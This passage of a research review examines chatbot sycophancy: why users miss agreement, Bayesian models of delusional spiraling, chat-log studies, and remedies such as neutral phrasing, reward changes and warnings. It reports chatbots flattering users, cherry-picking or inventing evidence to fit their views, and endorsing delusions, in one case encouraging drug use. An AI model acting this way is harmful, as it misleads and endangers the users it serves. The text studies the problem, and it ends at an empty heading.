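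### Why people like flattery they can see through

Research on human flattery may explain why onlookers seem to notice more than users do. Gordon's 1996 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that flattery and other ways of winning favour generally make people like the person who uses them, but work better on their target than on onlookers. Vonk (2002) attributed this difference largely to vanity. People like to think well of themselves, so they accept a compliment that an onlooker would question.

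The studies of chatbots fit this pattern. The readers who easily recognised sycophancy were looking at conversations that flattered somebody else, whereas Rathje and colleagues' participants were hearing support for their own views. But the questions also differed, since readers judged whether a chatbot agreed or flattered, while users mostly judged whether it was biased or trustworthy. None of these studies put the same questions to a user and an onlooker about the same conversation, which would be a better comparison.

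Vanity better explains why users believe a chatbot's praise than why they believe its agreement. A tenant has to be a little vain to believe that her question is brilliant, but not to believe that the chatbot is right about the 14 days, because she already thought so herself. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* suggests that people who think they are talking sense may see a chatbot's agreement as entirely appropriate. Vanity may still make the tenant readier to accept the agreement if she is proud of having been right.

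Knowing that praise is insincere does not cancel its effect. Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer that praised some of them. The researchers told one group that the praise had nothing to do with their work. This group still felt better, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more than people who received plain feedback did. They responded much like a group who believed that the praise was sincere.

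Chan and Sengupta (2010) studied flattery from a shop that was obviously trying to sell something. People discounted the compliments when they thought about them, but they also kept a more favourable gut reaction, which better predicted their later behaviour. Source vigilance may therefore affect what people say about a flatterer more than how they respond to one.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Some saw a banner above the chat that read, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The warning lowered trust in the chatbot's integrity by 0.18 standard deviations, so the average person who saw it trusted the chatbot less than about 57 percent of people who saw no warning did. People who saw the warning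 also rated the chatbot as slightly less objective and were slightly less willing to use it again.

People who saw the warning felt just as understood, validated and cared for as people who did not, and they were not clearly less convinced that they had been in the right. A banner that said only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect even on trust. Telling people about sycophancy did change some of their ratings, which suggests that participants who saw no warning had not fully allowed for it themselves.

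Ibrahim and colleagues offer several possible reasons why the warning changed opinions of the chatbot but little else. One is that people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. A user could then believe the banner and still think the chatbot agreed with her because she was right, like the participant who thought he had made good points about self-driving cars.

### Is praise easier to notice than agreement?

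Users probably notice agreement, not only praise. Onlookers recognised uncritical agreement slightly better than obsequiousness. Sun and Wang's participants also saw more difference between chatbots that adapted to their opinions and those that did not (4.58 against 4.01) than between complimentary and neutral ones.

The evidence suggests that praise makes people suspicious but agreement usually does not. Onlookers trusted a chatbot less when they thought it was fawning, but not when they thought it was just agreeable. Reddit users often said that effusive phrases gave ChatGPT away. In Sun and Wang's experiment, agreement seemed less authentic only when it came with compliments.

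We would also expect this from the plausibility check. Excessive praise can seem false in itself, and it suggests a motive. Agreement has an innocent explanation that the user already accepts, which is that she is right. To reject that explanation, she would have to doubt her own opinion.

Praise does not always make users suspicious, though. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, talking to sycophantic chatbots led people to rate themselves higher, relative to the average person, on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred sycophantic replies whether the tone was warm or neutral. Users may find a slightly exaggerated compliment as plausible as agreement, particularly if it concerns something they are proud of.

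A direct test would give people the same false answer in four forms, with or without praise and with or without agreement with an opinion they had already stated. The researchers could ask each participant what the chatbot would have told someone with the opposite opinion, then check the guess by stating that opinion to the chatbot. Participants who expected it to disagree, when it would have agreed, would have missed the sycophancy. Trust ratings cannot show whether users notice sycophancy, because users may trust a chatbot they know is agreeable or distrust an honest one that was rude to them.

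If praise does arouse more suspicion than agreement, removing only the praise could backfire. A chatbot that stopped calling questions brilliant but still endorsed users' mistakes would irritate users less, and they would also be less likely to be on their guard. Sun and Wang's results give some support to this worry, since their participants found the chatbot most authentic when it agreed with them in a neutral, professional tone.

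## What does repeated agreement do to beliefs and decisions?

Users seldom grow suspicious of a chatbot that agrees with them, but perhaps they have little reason to. Suppose a woman thinks the damp patch on her ceiling is only condensation, and a chatbot wrongly agrees. She believes the same thing after the conversation as before. If a chatbot's mistaken agreement changes nothing, users lose little by failing to notice the mistake.

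### The case that agreement is harmless

Much of Mercier's work supports this objection. He thinks people are more often too stubborn than too credulous, and in an essay in Reason he adds that most of their misconceptions have little effect on what they do. For example, most of those who accused Hillary Clinton's aides of abusing children in a restaurant did nothing more than leave it one-star reviews. When a false belief and a harmful act go together, he thinks the belief usually follows the act, because people look for reasons to do what they already want to do. He applies this to flattery too, arguing that when people lavish praise on an autocrat and also obey him, they do both because the same political conditions make both prudent, not because the praise causes the obedience.

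A chatbot's agreement would then be one more excuse for something the user was going to do anyway. Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, make a similar argument about false claims in general. They accept that misinformation shapes the form a mistaken belief takes, such as the idea that vaccines cause autism, but they don't accept that it therefore causes people to refuse vaccines. Lee and Albarracín (2026), in *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, likewise describe the link between belief and behaviour as often modest and dependent on context.

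Some experiments with chatbots also suggest that people are hard to influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject arose naturally. This shifted their opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

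But 40 percent of the people with the covert version never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The chatbot mostly lacked opportunities to persuade people, and the open conversation shows that their opinions could change when it had one. A sycophantic chatbot doesn't need a particular topic to come up, because it can agree with any opinion the user expresses.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* provides more direct support. In this experiment, 1,968 people talked to GPT-4 about issues such as housing and immigration. When the researchers told the chatbot to weaken participants' views, participants became less confident in them, and the effect lasted up to 21 days. Participants did not become more confident when the researchers told it to strengthen their views. This second result conflicts with Rathje and colleagues' finding that validation from chatbots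 made political attitudes more extreme. Naveed and Fain found that people became more confident after discussing a policy with a chatbot, but the increase was similar however sycophantic the chatbot was.

### Harmless compared with what?

The objection overlooks how sure the woman is that her damp patch is condensation. Suppose an inspection costs $100 and an undetected leak would do $800 of damage. If she is 80 percent sure that the patch is condensation, the expected damage is $160, so she should pay for the inspection. If the chatbot's agreement makes her 90 percent sure, the expected damage falls to $80, and she may reasonably skip it, even though she thought the patch was condensation all along.

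Someone can therefore become more confident in a belief without changing it, or change a belief without acting on it. Mercier's examples mostly concern distant matters that few people could act on, such as a politician's aides. But users often ask chatbots about their own homes, jobs and relationships, where a belief is more likely to guide a decision.

The objection also compares the user with someone who never asked. If she would otherwise have asked a plumber or an honest chatbot, agreement deprives her of the correction she would have received. That loss can be substantial. According to Velez and colleagues, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that such conversations lowered belief by 10.7 points even among people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average.

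A chatbot that withholds a correction leaves the user worse off than one that gives it, even if, as Mercier would point out, she made the mistake on her own.

### Examples chosen to fit the user's guess

An agreeing chatbot can also supply what looks like new evidence. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how this can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly from what she sees. In their model, a user has some initial evidence, d₀, and settles on a hypothesis, h\*. She tells the chatbot, which replies with an example, d₁. An honest chatbot draws the example from the world as it is. A sycophantic one draws it from the world as it would be if h\* were true. In both cases she revises her belief in each hypothesis, h, with Bayes' rule:

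p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

This calculation is correct for an honest example but fails for a sycophantic one, because she does not know that her guess determined what she saw.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. People see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. In their version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people guess a narrower rule, such as even numbers that go up by two.

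One round of the puzzle shows how the model works. Suppose the numbers run from 2 to 20 and may repeat. There are 1,000 sequences of three even numbers, and only eight of them go up by two. A player thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the rule is even numbers that go up by two (the narrow rule) and a 40 percent chance that it is any even numbers (the broad rule). She states the narrow rule, and a sycophantic chatbot shows her 8-10-12. Her chance of seeing that sequence was one in eight under the narrow rule but one in 1,000 under the broad rule. Her confidence in the narrow rule therefore rises from 60 to 99.5 percent, although that rule is wrong.

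An honest chatbot would pick any of the 1,000 sequences, such as 14-2-8, and 992 of them would rule out her guess at once.

Suppose 1,000 players start with the same beliefs, and 600 of them state the narrow rule while 400 state the broad one. If the chatbot is sycophantic, the 600 become almost certain of the wrong rule, and nearly all of the 400 become certain of the right one. The average belief in the wrong rule is still 60 percent, but almost every player is now sure of one rule or the other.

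Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general. Players base their guesses on their beliefs, and the chatbot bases its examples on their guesses, so each example appears exactly as often as the players would have predicted. On average, the examples therefore cannot bring players closer to the truth. But a player who keeps stating the same guess keeps getting examples that seem to confirm it.

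### What happened when people played

In the experiment, 557 people played three rounds with GPT-5.1. In each round they saw a sequence, stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. The first sequence was always 2-4-6, and the researchers varied how the chatbot chose the next two.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
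|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the ordinary chatbot, which had no instructions about sequences. People who used the ordinary chatbot did about as well as those whose chatbot was instructed to choose sequences that fit their guess. In a fifth group, the researchers told the chatbot to praise the player's thinking but gave it no instructions about choosing sequences, and 11.8 percent of players found the rule. Praise seems to have mattered less than the choice of sequences.

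The sequences chosen to fit a player's guess also obeyed the true rule, so they contained no errors, and checking whether each message was plausible would not have helped. The player needed to ask which sequences the chatbot was leaving out.

The evidence on discovery is weaker than the headline comparison between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot suggests. The difference there is large, but Batista and Griffiths added that comparison as an exploratory analysis. They had planned to compare sequences that fit the guess with sequences that contradicted it, and that difference (8.4 against 14.1 percent) could easily be due to chance. Random sequences may have worked better than contradicting ones because they ruled out more guesses at once. A player who guesses "up by two" and then sees 2-8-14, which contradicts the guess, can still think the numbers must go up in equal steps.

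The effect on confidence is clearer. Among players who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points when the sequences fit their guesses and fell by 15.8 when the sequences contradicted them. The largest change in the experiment was a 57-point drop among players who saw random sequences. The ordinary chatbot raised confidence only slightly, and its main effect was to keep players from feeling the doubt that most of them should have felt. However, 16 percent of the random group dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with 2 percent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, which may have distorted the comparison somewhat.

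### How agreement can build up to a false certainty

In longer conversations, each reply can influence what the user says next. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, by Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, models this process. They wanted to explain cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. Within weeks of talking with a chatbot, he came to believe that he was living in a false universe. On its advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

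The model concerns a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe. The user starts out undecided, at 50 percent. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70 percent sure of an answer, she states that answer 70 percent of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. When it is impartial, it picks at random and reports accurately. When it is sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up.
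4. The user revises her belief with Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Suppose a user happens to begin by saying that vaccines are dangerous. The chatbot supports her, and her confidence in that claim rises to 60 percent, which makes her more likely to repeat it. If she repeats it three more times and the chatbot supports her each time, her confidence rises to 69, 77 and then 84 percent. Once she has heard twelve more reports for the false claim than for the true one, she is over 99 percent sure of it. The chatbot supports whatever she says, without aiming to convince her of anything, so an early remark can decide what she ends up believing.

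Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how many users became at least 99 percent sure of the false answer. With an impartial chatbot, fewer than 1 percent should become that certain under these settings. The rate was clearly higher even when the chatbot was sycophantic in only one round in ten, and it reached half when the chatbot was always sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths' result has the same form, in that users who begin undecided become certain but end up evenly split.

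A chatbot that invented evidence at random misled some people, but fewer than one that invented evidence to match the user's opinion.

Next, the researchers limited the sycophantic chatbot to true evidence but let it choose which evidence to present. It still misled some users, though fewer than before. A user who states the false answer hears true evidence for it 64 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent from an impartial chatbot. The rate is higher because the sycophantic chatbot chooses between two pieces of evidence, and at least one usually supports her. If the conversation had no time limit and the chatbot always selected evidence this way, about 15 percent of users would at some point become 99 percent sure of the false answer.

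The most important assumption is that the user thinks the chatbot is impartial, so Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows it may be sycophantic and works out how sycophantic it is as they talk. False certainty became much rarer, but it was still more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10 and 50 percent of replies were sycophantic. Above 50 percent, the user noticed the pattern and stopped relying on what the chatbot said. A chatbot that selected which true facts to share misled her more often than one that made facts up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

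This informed user starts out considering every degree of sycophancy equally likely and reasons correctly from there. Averaged over those degrees, her chance of ever becoming 99 percent sure of the false answer is at most about 1 percent. The large effects therefore depend on users who do not suspect sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small increase matters when a billion people use chatbots, since 0.1 percent of them is a million people.

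Real users could be safer than the simulated ones because they can hear from friends, newspapers and doctors, whereas the simulated users hear only from the chatbot. But real users could also be more vulnerable because, unlike the simulated users, they may count the same argument twice when a chatbot rephrases it.

### Conversations that went wrong

An experiment that tried to make people delusional would be unethical, so researchers have studied chat logs donated by people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed 390,447 messages in the logs of 19 such people. An AI flagged 15.3 percent of the users' messages and 28.6 percent of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

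The researchers then tested whether earlier messages helped predict later ones. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fit the data much better than one in which chatbots only echoed users. Users had a strong but brief effect on chatbots. Chatbots had a weaker immediate effect on users, but it lasted longer and exceeded the users' effect after about two turns. Chandra and colleagues' model describes this kind of feedback.

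However, the strongest influence over whole conversations was the chatbot's effect on itself. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. This differs from sycophancy in the simple sense of agreeing with the user's latest remark, and a chatbot that stopped copying users might still repeat its own earlier mistakes.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5 percent of their messages in the chat logs it examined, for example by comparing an idea to intellectual property worth billions.

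In these logs, delusional messages from a chatbot tended to precede delusional messages from the user. This order does not prove that the chatbot caused the user's delusional messages, since a worsening illness could produce the same sequence. Most of the participants also came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so the logs are weak evidence about ordinary users.

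### Do agreeable chatbots push decisions apart?

If agreement pushes people further the way they already lean, people who lean in opposite directions should end up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with 1,510 Americans and 30 kinds of decision, including investing money, forecasting a company's earnings and judging a policy. In one task, participants had $3 and chose how much to send to a stranger. The researchers doubled the amount sent, but it had a 10 percent chance of being lost.

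Each participant faced ten of the tasks. They first said which way they were leaning. For some tasks they then decided without help, and for others they decided after talking for up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. Even the ordinary chatbot mostly raised arguments that supported the participant's leaning.

Without a chatbot, the final decisions of people with opposite leanings differed by about 1.03 standard deviations. After a conversation with the ordinary chatbot, the gap shrank by 0.22, to about 0.81. Of 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the chatbot would push people apart.

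With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about 1.00, which was not measurably different from the gap with no chatbot. The experiment was large enough to rule out an increase of more than about 0.04 standard deviations. On average, then, the more sycophantic chatbot did no harm to decisions compared with no advice. But it removed nearly all of the convergence that the ordinary chatbot had produced, so opposing arguments lost most of the influence they would have had on people.

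The ordinary chatbot did not make people with opposite leanings more confident in those leanings. Its effect did not differ clearly between moral and other tasks, or between questions with a correct answer and matters of preference. Only one of the 30 tasks, in which people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee, showed even weak evidence that the chatbot moved people's answers further apart.

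Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study became more confident that they had made the best decision. Where a decision had a correct answer, they also became more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, so at least some of that confidence was justified. In Batista and Griffiths' puzzle, the ordinary chatbot made people more confident without helping them find the rule. The results probably differed because of what the chatbots told people. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot offered facts and some opposing arguments, and decisions converged more when it offered more of them. If a chatbot shows a puzzle player only sequences that fit her guess, she gets no evidence against it.

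The experiment does not settle what repeated agreement does, because participants had only one short conversation about each decision. Most of them probably did not care deeply about bags of coffee or an imaginary company's earnings. People had more at stake in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts, where those the chatbot sided with were less willing to apologise than those it criticised.

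### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

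This experiment did not support the model of growing certainty. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than people who talked to the neutral one, and their certainty did not grow from session to session. They also did not become less intellectually humble or rate themselves higher compared with the average person. However, they reported stronger intentions to follow the chatbot's advice. The chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations, and participants could choose a new topic each time, so the experiment did not test weeks of agreement about a single belief.

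The effects were on how participants felt about other people. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. They still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker than in the neutral group. Both differences are small, at about 0.2 standard deviations, and the researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure.

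The finding that human interaction feels more effortful comes from a separate experiment with a single conversation, so it does not show a change over time. 592 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot, then imagined discussing it with someone they would normally ask for advice. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

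This could lead to more errors even if agreement never makes anyone more certain, because friends and relatives are among the people most likely to object to a bad idea. In the three-week study, participants with the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with other people as those with the neutral one, so they still had chances to hear objections. But people who feel they have already talked a plan through have less reason to mention it to friends, who then can't object to it.

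## What helps people check an answer that agrees with them?

If a user no longer takes her plans to friends who might object, either she or the chatbot has to find the faults in them. She can keep her opinion out of the question, which leaves the model less to agree with. Developers can stop rewarding agreement in training. An agreeable answer doesn't give her a reason to look again, but a warning, an opposing argument or a habit of checking can. Researchers have tested most changes to models without users, so it is often unclear how much those changes help people.

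### Asking without telling

The woman with the damp patch on her ceiling could tell a chatbot that she thinks it is condensation, or she could ask whether it is. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of difference in phrasing affects sycophancy. They started with 40 yes-or-no questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They reworded each one as plain statements, beliefs ("I believe that...") and convictions ("I am convinced that..."). GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version, and two AI graders scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

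Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and replies to the other versions scored 24 percentage points higher. Models were also more sycophantic when the user sounded more certain. Daniel Khashabi, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, also said that "the more emphatic you are, the more sycophantic the model is" when he spoke to O'Brien (2026) for *AI is so sycophantic there’s a Reddit channel called ‘AITA’*.

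Dubois and colleagues also told the models to rewrite the user's statement as a question, then answer that question. They estimated that this cut the odds of a reply scoring above any given level of sycophancy by about 62 percent. When a separate model did the rewriting, the odds fell by about 81 percent, probably because the answering model never saw the original statement. Telling the model to answer "without being sycophantic" cut the odds by only about 46 percent.

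Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" had a smaller effect, a fall of about 21 percent. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) might lead one to expect a larger benefit, since it found that models agree more with opinions stated in the first person than in the third.

The topics had no correct answers, so these results show that models became less agreeable but can't show whether they became more accurate. A vague reply could also score well, and Dubois and colleagues warn that rewriting could make models evasive or change what the user meant. Half of the replies in their main experiment scored 1 or less, so many were hardly sycophantic to begin with.

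A user can reword her question herself to hide her opinion. The chatbot could still guess it from "Is it condensation?", so she might do better to ask what causes damp patches and how to tell the causes apart. In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, people did far better when the examples did not depend on their guess. But hiding an opinion works only if the chatbot can't learn it another way, such as from a note from an earlier conversation.

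A neutral question also makes the chatbot's agreement more informative. A partial sycophant like the one described earlier cannot echo an opinion it does not know, so its agreement is as informative as that of an equally accurate honest source. The user can still write down her own answer before she asks, which may help her resist the chatbot if it gives a different, wrong answer.

### Changing what training rewards

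Rephrasing doesn't change the model's tendency to agree. Myra Cheng, who led the experiments on personal conflicts, told O'Brien that companies might have to retrain their models to favor different answers.

One possibility is to include raters who do not share the user's beliefs. In the earlier example, raters who shared her beliefs missed 50 errors that suited her and 16 that didn't. If half of the raters held the opposite beliefs, the group would miss about 33 of each. The total would be the same, but the missed errors would no longer favor her beliefs.

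Using raters who don't share the user's belief would not help if raters choose supportive answers out of tact, since they can be tactful about opinions they reject. The crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' study judged answers to other people's misconceptions, and they still sometimes preferred the false answer. Developers could hide the user's opinion from raters, but raters would then find it harder to judge whether the reply suited the conversation. None of the studies described here compares raters who share the user's belief with raters who don't.

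When a question has a known answer, developers can reward the model for getting it right. In the example about Australia's capital, the model agreed with a mistaken user 65 percent of the time after training. If an automatic check adds another point for the correct answer, "Canberra" scores half a point higher than agreeing with the user, and the same training lowers agreement to about 3 percent.

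*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes an early attempt to train models on known answers. The researchers found that models would endorse a wrong sum if the user did, even when they could otherwise identify it as wrong. Further training on generated examples, in which the user's opinion had no bearing on the correct answer, stopped the models from following the user's mistakes. This worked best after the researchers removed claims the model could not assess on its own, since those examples cannot teach it to favor its own knowledge over the user's opinion.

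Developers can also penalise agreement directly, but too large a penalty makes the model disagree with users who are right. In the capital example, a penalty of 1.5 points exactly cancels the raters' preference for agreement, and the model is right 99.5 percent of the time whatever the user thinks. A penalty of 3 points gives disagreement the same advantage that agreement had before. The model then corrects nearly everyone who is wrong, but it also tells users who are right that they are wrong 65 percent of the time. Developers would miss these errors if they tested the model only with users who were wrong.

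Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, tried to avoid this by separating two goals, that a model should keep its answer when a user merely insists and change it when the evidence changes. They split the reward into five parts, for resisting pressure, staying faithful to the information supplied, keeping a consistent position, not agreeing too readily, and being factually correct. Across five models, this training reduced sycophancy on all their measures. It also lowered, by up to 17 points, the models' tendency to adopt an answer the user had suggested, although the training had not included that kind of pressure.

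A user who objects to an answer may be right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that training against sycophancy can also make models worse at revising their answers when they should. A user who corrected such a model about her own salary would have to argue with it. Claude Sonnet 5's "wet blanket" replies are a milder form of over-correction.

Known answers are also least available where people most often seek personal advice, for example on whether to forgive a brother. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, quotes figures that Anthropic published in 2026 on how people ask Claude for guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality.

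### Why a suspect source makes people reason better

Even a well-trained model will sometimes agree with a mistake, and the user then has to catch it. An experiment in *Beware of vested interests* (Gierth and Bromme, 2020) suggests that people can think more carefully when they have a reason to.

Copeland, Gunawan and Bies-Hernandez showed participants conclusions that two people had drawn from a survey of an invented town, and asked whether each conclusion was justified. Participants knew that one of the two people was a respected member of the community and the other a corrupt local politician. One conclusion was that some tennis players are married, because some married people are skiers and all skiers are tennis players. This conclusion follows, but it would not if only some skiers were tennis players, because those skiers might all be single.

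Participants were better at spotting unjustified conclusions when these came from the politician, and they were not significantly worse at recognising his justified ones. They seem to have examined the logic more closely, because if distrust had only made them stricter, they should also have rejected more of his good arguments. In a second experiment, participants showed the same advantage when the source was a mechanic without a college education instead of a psychology professor. But in a later replication, Boucher found this effect of expertise only among people who scored low on a test of reflective thinking.

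Gierth and Bromme tested the idea on statistics. They introduce the problem with the following figures, which show why people often misread such data.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Got better | 98 | 63 |
| Did not get better | 49 | 21 |

Most people notice the 98 and choose drug A, but only two thirds of its patients recovered, compared with three quarters of those on drug B. In the experiment, a similar table compared the effects of chocolate milk and plain milk on memory, and a man called Martin Neumann misinterpreted it in a tweet. The researchers told some of their 507 participants that he was a lobbyist for a chocolate milk producer, and told others that he was a scientist or a spokesman for public health insurance.

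About 33 percent of participants read the table correctly when the lobbyist argued against his own product, compared with about 54 percent when he argued for it. Which side the scientist or the insurance spokesman took made no clear difference.

The lobbyist, Neumann, was always wrong, so participants who assumed that Neumann was lying would have chosen the right answer without doing any arithmetic. The benefit was larger among people who were good with numbers, which suggests that at least some of them did the arithmetic, although the estimates are imprecise.

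The results are less encouraging for chatbots. Only 58 percent of participants could remember Neumann's profession, and the analysis left out the rest. People need to notice a source before they can be suspicious of it. They also seem to need the source to have an obvious motive, such as a commission, which a chatbot doesn't earn.

### Why warnings do less

A warning label is meant to make users suspicious of an answer that agrees with them. The sycophancy banner described earlier slightly lowered trust in the chatbot but did little else, possibly because the users who saw it had little to inspect. Copeland's participants could look at the premises and Neumann's readers could look at the table, but a user who describes a quarrel with her sister has only her own account of it.

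Knowing about sycophancy helped more in the simulations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. But after every reply, the simulated user recalculated how far to trust the chatbot, and someone who has only glanced at a warning banner probably won't do that.

Paying people for accuracy can make them warier of an AI. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments in which 3,132 people could answer or decline difficult questions. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With the AI available, people almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident.

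When the researchers rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, people asked for and followed the AI's advice less, answered more accurately and declined to answer more often. They still declined far less often than people who had no AI. The advice was always wrong, so anyone who ignored it was better off, and we cannot tell from these experiments whether the payments made people more discerning or only more suspicious. Stein and colleagues, who used both true and false claims, found that payments did little to reduce partisan bias.

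### Chatbots that argue back

An opposing argument gives the user something to inspect. Cheng suggested to O'Brien that developers could have chatbots begin some replies with "Wait a minute". Hall and Hart (2026) tested a chatbot that challenges its users in *Computers in Human Behavior*. According to the Korean blogger Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), each of 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model without special instructions.

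People who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

Hall and Hart interpret the longer replies as a sign that people were thinking harder. But the experiment did not measure whether anyone made a better decision, and people can write at length to defend a mistake. Tomaino explains in *From People to Prompts* (2026) that arguing makes people come up with reasons for what they already believe, which strengthens the belief.

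His experiments with Jung suggest that people may argue less with a chatbot than with a person. Participants talked to an AI that was trying to change their minds, and the researchers told some of them that it was human. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and were more easily persuaded. They seem to have thought that arguing was pointless because an AI could not change its mind. When the researchers told participants that it could, they argued more, and the AI's persuasive advantage over a supposed human shrank.

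A user may therefore accept a correction from a chatbot that she would have resisted from her husband. Because she resists less, she may also accept a false correction. The effect could weaken as people learn that many chatbots back down when a user objects.

How a chatbot challenges people matters too. *Designed to Agree*, a post on the Substack newsletter Tech and Social Cohesion, describes two experiments in which 1,035 Americans discussed their political views with chatbots that disagreed with them. One chatbot was blunt. Another hedged its claims and acknowledged the participant's side, and a third also paraphrased what people said and asked them questions. People who talked to the third chatbot became less extreme in their views, less hostile to opponents and more intellectually humble. The experiments measured attitudes, so they do not show whether people became better at spotting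 errors.

Giving reasons for both sides is a gentler alternative. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people with opposite leanings made more similar decisions when the chatbot offered more opposing arguments. Dolan (2026) reports in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* that chatbots with balanced viewpoints can earn the trust of people with varied ideologies, including strong believers in conspiracy theories. Balance is less useful when one side is wrong. Someone who thinks antibiotics cure flu needs to hear that they don't, and reasons for each view could leave her thinking that doctors are divided.

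### Checking well

The surest way to catch an error in an AI answer that agrees with you is to look for the answer elsewhere, but people can check and still miss the error. *Beyond checking* (Wei and Shang, 2026), a review of how students verify what AI tells them, describes a study in which 15 students worked on tasks that contained plausible falsehoods from ChatGPT. On the first task, seven got the answer wrong even after checking it by asking the chatbot again or looking at other sources. The study was tiny and used a model from 2023, so its failure rate is weak evidence about today's users.

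Wei and Shang distinguish between starting a check, doing it well and reaching a justified conclusion. Asking the same model to reconsider may expose an inconsistency, but the model may repeat the error. Outside sources help only if they are competent, relevant and independent of one another. A plumber with a moisture meter would meet that standard for the damp patch, unlike three websites that copied the same paragraph.

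A belief can also bias how someone searches for evidence. If the woman looks up "signs of condensation", many of the signs she finds will match her ceiling. She would learn more by searching for how a leak looks different from condensation. None of the 14 main studies that Wei and Shang examined measured both whether a check succeeded and whether the person then relied on the AI appropriately, so there is little evidence about which habits work best.

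Verification tools can prompt people to check. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was absurdly wrong. Verification tools made them more sceptical, which is useful when the chatbot is wrong.

Lee recommends asking first for the strongest objection, hiding the answer one hopes for, and talking to at least one person before a major decision. He presents these as working rules based on the research, not as tested remedies. Asking for objections is useful because even a sycophantic model can satisfy that request by criticising the user's plan. It will probably object to a good plan too, so the user still has to judge whether the objection is serious.

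### What stands in the way

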